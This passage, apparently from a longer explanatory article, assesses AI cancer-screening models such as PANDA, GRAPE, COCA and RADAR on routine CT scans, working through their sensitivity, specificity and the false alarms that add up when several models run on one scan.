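| Chest scans | 492 | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| Consecutive hospital patients | 16,420 | 84.6% | 99.0% |

In the nine-center test, PANDA detected 96.5% of the ductal adenocarcinomas, including 92.2% of those under 2 centimeters. It was much less reliable at identifying the type of lesion. Its accuracy was 81.4% overall but averaged only 52.6% across the eight types, so it must have done poorly on some of the rarer ones.

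On 291 non-contrast scans, PANDA's sensitivity for ductal adenocarcinoma was 34 percentage points higher than the average of 33 radiologists. Fifteen pancreas specialists then read contrast scans of the same patients, and PANDA's sensitivity on the non-contrast scans was still 13 points higher than their average.

The test on consecutive patients is the most relevant to screening because it didn't select clear cases. It included 20,530 people scanned at checkups, in emergency departments, as outpatients or as inpatients. Cao and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for this test, but these figures must come from only the 4,110 scans read by an upgraded model. The original model read the first 16,420 scans and found 84.6% of their 179 lesions. Even if the upgraded model had found all 166 lesions in its scans, the combined sensitivity would be only 92.0%.

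The 99.9% specificity also excludes people who were found to have another disease in or near the pancreas. It corresponds to about four false alarms among nearly 4,000 people, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice as high. Cao and colleagues calculate that in the general population PANDA would find 11 cancers and raise 100 false alarms per 100,000 people, which gives a positive predictive value of about 10%. With twice as many false alarms, it would be about 5%, still slightly better than the 4.4% they cite for mammography.

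The US Food and Drug Administration designated PANDA a breakthrough device in April 2025. The designation speeds up the development and review of devices for life-threatening conditions (Liu, 2025, *FDA calls Alibaba's AI model for early pancreatic cancer screening a breakthrough*), but it is not an approval to sell the device.

### The stomach, the bowel and the aorta

GRAPE, DAMO's 2025 stomach-cancer model, raises far more false alarms than the upgraded PANDA. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) review it in *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*. Its developers trained it on 3,470 people with stomach cancer and 3,250 without. On patients from other hospitals, it had an AUC of 0.927, a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 90.5%. That specificity means about 9,500 false alarms per 100,000 healthy people, compared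 with about 100 for the upgraded PANDA.

The stomach is harder to read than the pancreas, for much the same reasons the esophagus is. It is hollow, it may be full or empty during the scan, and its inner lining is only about 0.7 to 1.5 millimeters thick.

In two regional hospitals, 24.5% and 17.7% of the people GRAPE flagged had stomach cancer. These percentages depend on how common the disease was in each group. The sensitivity and specificity estimated at each hospital imply that about 1.8% of the people counted at one and 3.1% at the other had the disease. If only one in 1,000 had it, fewer than 2% of GRAPE's warnings would be correct at either hospital.

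Zhang and colleagues reported that GRAPE also flagged scans of seven patients taken 2 to 10 months before diagnosis. EHangzhou gave the number as 11. Both figures could be right if the team searched the earlier scans of 11 patients and the model flagged those of seven, but neither account confirms this.

A much larger trial, Zhejiang Cancer Hospital's *Clinical Evaluation of GRAPE Model for Gastric Cancer Screening*, is now recruiting. It aims to enroll one million people aged 18 to 80 who are having a CT scan of the chest and abdomen. At a specificity of 90.5%, GRAPE would raise about 95,000 false alarms among them. One endoscopist doing 20 examinations a day, 250 days a year, would need 19 years to check them all. The trial will therefore need a stricter threshold, a careful review of the warnings or many endoscopists.

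COCA, the bowel-cancer model, has a much lower false-alarm rate. AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 99.8% in 18,419 consecutive patients at outside hospitals. COCA takes about 30 seconds to process a scan.

The aortic model, iAorta, checks scans for a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. Such a tear can kill within hours. Patients often have only stomach or back pain, so doctors may suspect another cause and order a plain scan. According to LatePost, iAorta cut the share of cases missed at first from 48.8% to 4.8%, and the average time to diagnosis from 4.3 hours to 1.7. iAorta has to receive the scan within minutes, whereas a warning about a possible tumor can wait for a specialist.

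### One model for 146 conditions

DAMO RADAR, which DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published in *Science* on 18 September 2026, covers 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs with a single model. DAMO says that a model for just one disease takes about two years to train, mainly because doctors have to outline so many lesions by hand.

RADAR learns from the reports that radiologists write for every scan. The team's paper, *RADAR*, describes a training set of more than 400,000 contrast scans and 15 million image-text pairs. There are about 37 pairs per scan because the team paired each organ or other structure separately with the matching part of the report. A statement about the liver, for example, is paired with the image of the liver rather than the whole abdomen.

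Models of this type usually turn each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector. Training makes the vectors of a true pair more similar than those of mismatched pairs. A common loss for image i is:

loss = −ln [exp(sim(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)]

Here v is an image vector, t is a text vector, sim measures their similarity, and τ controls how much weight the best match gets. The loss is computed from images and their reports, so training doesn't require anyone to outline lesions. Suppose an image of a liver has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report and 0.2 to each of three others. With τ at 0.2, the correct report gets 87% of the weight and the loss is 0.14. If all four were equally similar, the loss would be 1.39.

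RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000 hospital examinations. 澎湃新闻 reports that RADAR did better than 23 of 26 radiologists on scans from 300 patients, and that the other three, all senior, scored slightly higher. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. The radiologists read the scans without the symptoms, medical history and blood tests they would normally have, so they should do somewhat better in a hospital than in the test.

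An AUC of 0.913 is very good for a model that covers so many conditions, but it is too low for screening healthy people. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation for EAGLE, a threshold with 99% specificity would find only about 34% of cases. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (每日商报, 2026) gives a more recent average AUC of 0.95, which would raise the share to 50%. Both AUCs are averages, and some of the 146 conditions must be much easier to detect than others.

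RADAR also needs contrast CT. Zhang Ling, who leads DAMO's cancer screening work, told the newspaper that RADAR isn't yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms. Zhang sees specialist and general models as complementary, with the former providing precision and the latter breadth.

Training on reports is also limited for early cancer because a report contains only what the radiologist noticed, so an overlooked tumor enters the training data as healthy tissue. EAGLE's team avoided this by taking each tumor's position from endoscopy and pathology. RADAR could learn to match good radiologists, without their fatigue, but it would not easily learn from reports alone to find tumors that radiologists can't see.

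### General models for plain scans

OMAFound is a broader model that can work without dye. ShanghaiTech University's *Professor Xuejun Qian's Team at the School of Biomedical Engineering* (2026) describes how the team first trained it on more than 200,000 CT images by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without a doctor's labels. A typical exercise is to hide part of a scan and have the network fill it in. The team then trained OMAFound on labeled scans to detect breast and lung cancer. This second step is much like training a specialist model, except that the network has already learned what CT scans generally look like.

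OMAFound estimates a person's risk for each organ and overall. In more than 20,000 people who had low-dose CT, its accuracy was 82.2% for breast cancer and, for lung cancer, 88.0% in women and 86.1% in men. ShanghaiTech University doesn't define "accuracy". If it means the share of correct results, nearly 18 in 100 women would get a wrong result for breast cancer, and almost all of them would not have the disease. That would be far too many false alarms if each warning sent a woman straight to a mammogram.

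The model may be more useful as a prompt for radiologists. With its help, senior radiologists' sensitivity rose by an average of 38.9% for breast cancer and 16.0% for lung cancer, with no significant change in specificity. The gain was probably larger for breast cancer because radiologists rarely use CT to look for it.

A general model can be as accurate as a specialist one. Merlin, a general model for abdominal CT, outperformed a range of other automated tools, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). Many diseases change the same tissues, so training on one can help a model recognize another. To use either kind of model for screening, though, developers still have to measure how many healthy people it flags for each disease, which takes thousands of scans.

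### What else a chest scan shows

Some of the most useful extra information in a chest scan can be found without searching for a faint tumor. Arnon Makori told Gefen that a lung-screening scan can show fatty liver, as well as coronary calcium and bone loss.

All three follow fairly directly from Hounsfield values. Calcium in the arteries of the heart is much denser than the surrounding muscle and blood, and programs usually count voxels above 130 HU. The spine runs the length of every chest scan, and the spongy bone inside a vertebra has a lower value when it has lost mineral. A healthy liver is around 60 HU and fat is about −100, so a liver that is one-fifth fat would measure roughly:

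0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−100) = 28 HU

DAMO also has models for heart disease, osteoporosis and fatty liver, according to 每日商报. A chest scan includes only the upper part of the liver, but that is usually enough to measure liver fat, because fat tends to be spread through the whole organ.

Unlike a suspected tumor, these findings rarely require an urgent or invasive test. A doctor might recommend a cholesterol-lowering drug, a bone-density scan or drinking less alcohol. But the findings are common in older people, so a program that reports them will send results to far more patients than one that reports only cancer. Patients who already take a cholesterol drug may learn nothing new from their results.

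Breast lesions are more like esophageal cancer in this respect, because the tissue is on the scan but the radiologist is looking at something else. Radiology Business' *AI detects twice as many incidental lesions as radiologists* describes a study of 3,541 chest CT examinations. Two programs, one analyzing the images and the other the written reports, together cleared 92.6% of the examinations. Two radiologists reviewed the remaining 260 or so and confirmed 76 lesions that needed attention. The AI had identified more than twice as many as the radiologists who first read the scans, but with many more false alarms.

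That is at most about 29 confirmed lesions per 100 examinations reviewed. This yield is reasonable for a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but it would be poor if every flagged woman first had to come back for a mammogram.

### Can one scan check for seven cancers?

When DAMO announced EAGLE, 新快报 reported that a single non-contrast CT scan might eventually find the seven cancers that kill the most people in China. These are cancers of the lung, liver, stomach, bowel, esophagus, pancreas and breast. Neither an ordinary chest scan nor an abdominal scan includes all of these organs.

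| Cancer | Chest scan | Abdominal and pelvic scan | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Whole organ | Lowest part | OMAFound and many others |
| Esophagus | Nearly all | Lower end | EAGLE |
| Breast | Most or all | Little or none | OMAFound |
| Liver | Upper part | Whole organ | LiON, on contrast CT |
| Stomach | Upper part | Whole organ | GRAPE |
| Pancreas | Part or none | Whole organ | PANDA |
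| Bowel | Upper bends at most | Whole organ | COCA |

Under DAMO's plan, hospitals would use whichever chest or abdominal scans they already have and check each one for the cancers it can show. A chest-to-pelvis scan would include all seven organs, but it would expose a person who needed only a lung check to more radiation. A low-dose chest scan typically delivers around 1.5 millisieverts, while an ordinary scan of the abdomen and pelvis delivers several times as much. Opportunistic screening therefore adds no radiation only if hospitals don't extend the scan to look for more diseases.

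Evidence for the liver is also limited. DAMO's liver model, LiON, found 15 overlooked tumors in more than 10,000 patients during a two-month trial. According to Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases in clinical* (2026), these patients had contrast scans. The tumors averaged about 1 centimeter across and had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body. The result therefore can't show how well AI would detect primary liver cancer on a scan without contrast.

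A model can sometimes detect a tumor that lies outside the scan. In PANDA's chest CT test, the scan cut off all or part of the tumor in 67% of patients with pancreatic cancer. PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients whose tumor was entirely out of view, because a blocked pancreatic duct widens and the widened part may be visible. A 75-year-old woman in Shanghai had a chest scan for her lungs that didn't show her tumor, but PANDA flagged the widened duct. A contrast scan then found a 1.8-centimeter mass, of which only 1 millimeter was cancer, LatePost reports.

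This is an impressive case, but a chest scan is still not a full test of the pancreas, because many early tumors don't block the duct. Hospitals would need to tell patients which organs the scan covered. Otherwise, a patient told that "the AI found no cancer" may skip a bowel test that the scan could not replace.

LatePost puts the usual tests for all seven cancers at 3,000 yuan or more, compared with about 200 yuan for one plain scan. The scan would still be much cheaper if 7% of healthy people needed a follow-up costing 1,000 yuan, which would add about 70 yuan per person. But the lower price partly reflects that the scan is less able to prevent cancer. During an endoscopy of the stomach or bowel, a doctor can also find and remove growths before they become cancer.

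### How false alarms add up

A healthy person who takes several tests has several chances of a false alarm. If each of k tests has the same specificity and they make their errors independently, the share of healthy people with at least one false alarm is:

1 − specificityᵏ

For seven tests at 99% specificity, this is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%.

| Specificity of each test | Healthy people flagged by one test, per 100,000 | By at least one of seven tests |
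|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1,000 | 6,800 |
| 99.5% | 500 | 3,450 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 700 |

The errors may not be independent. A grainy scan or an inflamed digestive tract could cause false alarms from several models in the same person, so fewer people would receive a warning. The share of people with at least one false alarm could range from 1%, if the false alarms all fell on the same people, to 7.0%, if they never overlapped, so 6.8% is close to the worst case.

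DAMO's four cancer models have very different specificities: 99.9% for PANDA, 99.8% for COCA, 99.2% for EAGLE and 90.5% for GRAPE, the stomach model. Together they would give about 10.5% of healthy people at least one false alarm, compared with 1.1% without GRAPE. These totals are rough because the hospitals and patients differed between the tests, but improving GRAPE would clearly reduce false alarms more than refining the other three.

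Running more tests also finds more cancers, so the share of warnings that are correct doesn't necessarily fall. Suppose that 500 in 100,000 people have one of the seven cancers and that each test finds 90% of the cases of its cancer. Together the tests find 450 cancers and flag about 6,760 healthy people, so about 6% of those flagged have cancer, the same share as for EAGLE alone in the first example of 100,000 routine scans. However, the hospital has to call back more people.

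The balance between cancers found and false alarms differs for each cancer. A pancreas test with 99% specificity would find about 12 more cancers and raise 1,000 more false alarms per 100,000 people, while the same test at 99.9% would raise only 100 more false alarms. A hospital should therefore judge each model by the extra cancers it finds and the extra false alarms it raises, and leave out any that finds few cancers but leads to many unnecessary examinations.

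Repeated scans also add false alarms. If a healthy person had the seven tests every year for ten years, and each year's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. In practice, a harmless scar might trigger the same warning every year, so fewer people would have false alarms, but some would have them repeatedly.

The same problem is larger for general models. If RADAR reported all 146 conditions at 99% specificity each, about 77% of people with none of them would have at least one false alarm. False alarms matter less in RADAR's current use, because a radiologist is already examining a patient with symptoms and can dismiss a suggestion in seconds.

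### Keeping the number down

Developers could set stricter thresholds. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, each of seven tests would need a specificity of about 99.86%. Under the bell-curve assumption, EAGLE's sensitivity would then fall from 90% to about 68%. Because that loss is so large, it makes more sense to improve the models first. Cao and colleagues upgraded PANDA by retraining it on difficult cases, including its earlier mistakes. This removed more than 80% of the false alarms without reducing sensitivity.

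Radiologists can rule out many of the remaining false alarms by reviewing the scans. In the first 16,420 consecutive patients, PANDA raised 76 false alarms in people with no disease in or near the pancreas, and radiologists could easily rule out 70 of them. If review worked as well for all seven tests, the number of people flagged per 100,000 would fall from 6,800 to about 540. It probably wouldn't work as well for the esophagus, where radiologists often can't see an early tumor even when EAGLE marks it.

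Hospitals can also choose which models to run on each patient's scan. Few men need a breast model, and the age limits and risk-based thresholds suggested for EAGLE would suit the other models too.

A hospital could instead use OMAFound's risk score for the whole person. It could set one threshold to flag only the top 1% of overall scores, rather than recall everyone flagged by any of seven models, and then use the organ scores to choose the next test. The overall false-alarm rate would stay at about 1% however many cancers the score covered. The disadvantage is that a clear warning for a rare cancer might not raise the overall score enough to pass the threshold.

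A single endoscopy can follow up warnings of both esophageal and stomach cancer, because the endoscopist can continue from the esophagus into the stomach. EAGLE and GRAPE are therefore well suited to use together, especially in the parts of China where both cancers are common. Warnings about the pancreas, bowel or breast each need a separate examination.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

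Many people flagged for cancer have a different disease. Besides its 76 false alarms, PANDA flagged 80 people in the same group who had another disease in or near the pancreas. COCA's false alarms included people with ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease and appendicitis. Patients with these diseases may benefit from the warning, even though it was for the wrong disease.

Other findings mainly create more work for doctors and worry for patients. PANDA detected 26 lesions that doctors had not found at the first visit, and 13 of them were cysts or similar growths, most of which never cause harm. But once a cyst is in the medical record, the doctor has to decide whether to repeat the scan in six months. If the follow-up is another CT scan, it also exposes the patient to additional radiation, which the original opportunistic search had avoided.

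A hospital in Ningbo has the most experience using PANDA this way. According to R&D World, the model had analyzed more than 180,000 abdominal scans and flagged about 1,400 patients. Doctors decided that about 300 of them needed follow-up, and 20 had ductal adenocarcinoma. By early August 2026, the totals had reached more than 240,000 scans and 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, 每日商报 reports. Thirty-eight patients had surgery intended to cure them. The extra scans can't explain the whole increase from 20 to 84, so the later count probably includes other types of pancreatic cancer or patients whom doctors already suspected of having it.

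Those operations are a substantial benefit from scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. But the hospital doesn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up, its pancreas chief, Zhu Kelei, said in an article in The Globe and Mail (2026). Its computers sometimes froze when Zhu opened PANDA. Some patients may also refuse to come back because they suspect the hospital of trying to make money. PANDA is only one model, and its false-alarm rate is low. If seven models had each flagged as many people, the hospital would have had nearly 10,000 warnings to review instead of 1,400.

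Hospitals also have to decide what to tell patients before the scan. AJMC lists consent for incidental findings among the steps that COCA still needs before routine use. A person scanned for a cough has not agreed to a search for cancer in several other organs. A short form could let patients choose to hear about everything the software detects, including small cysts that will probably never matter, or only about findings that need prompt treatment.
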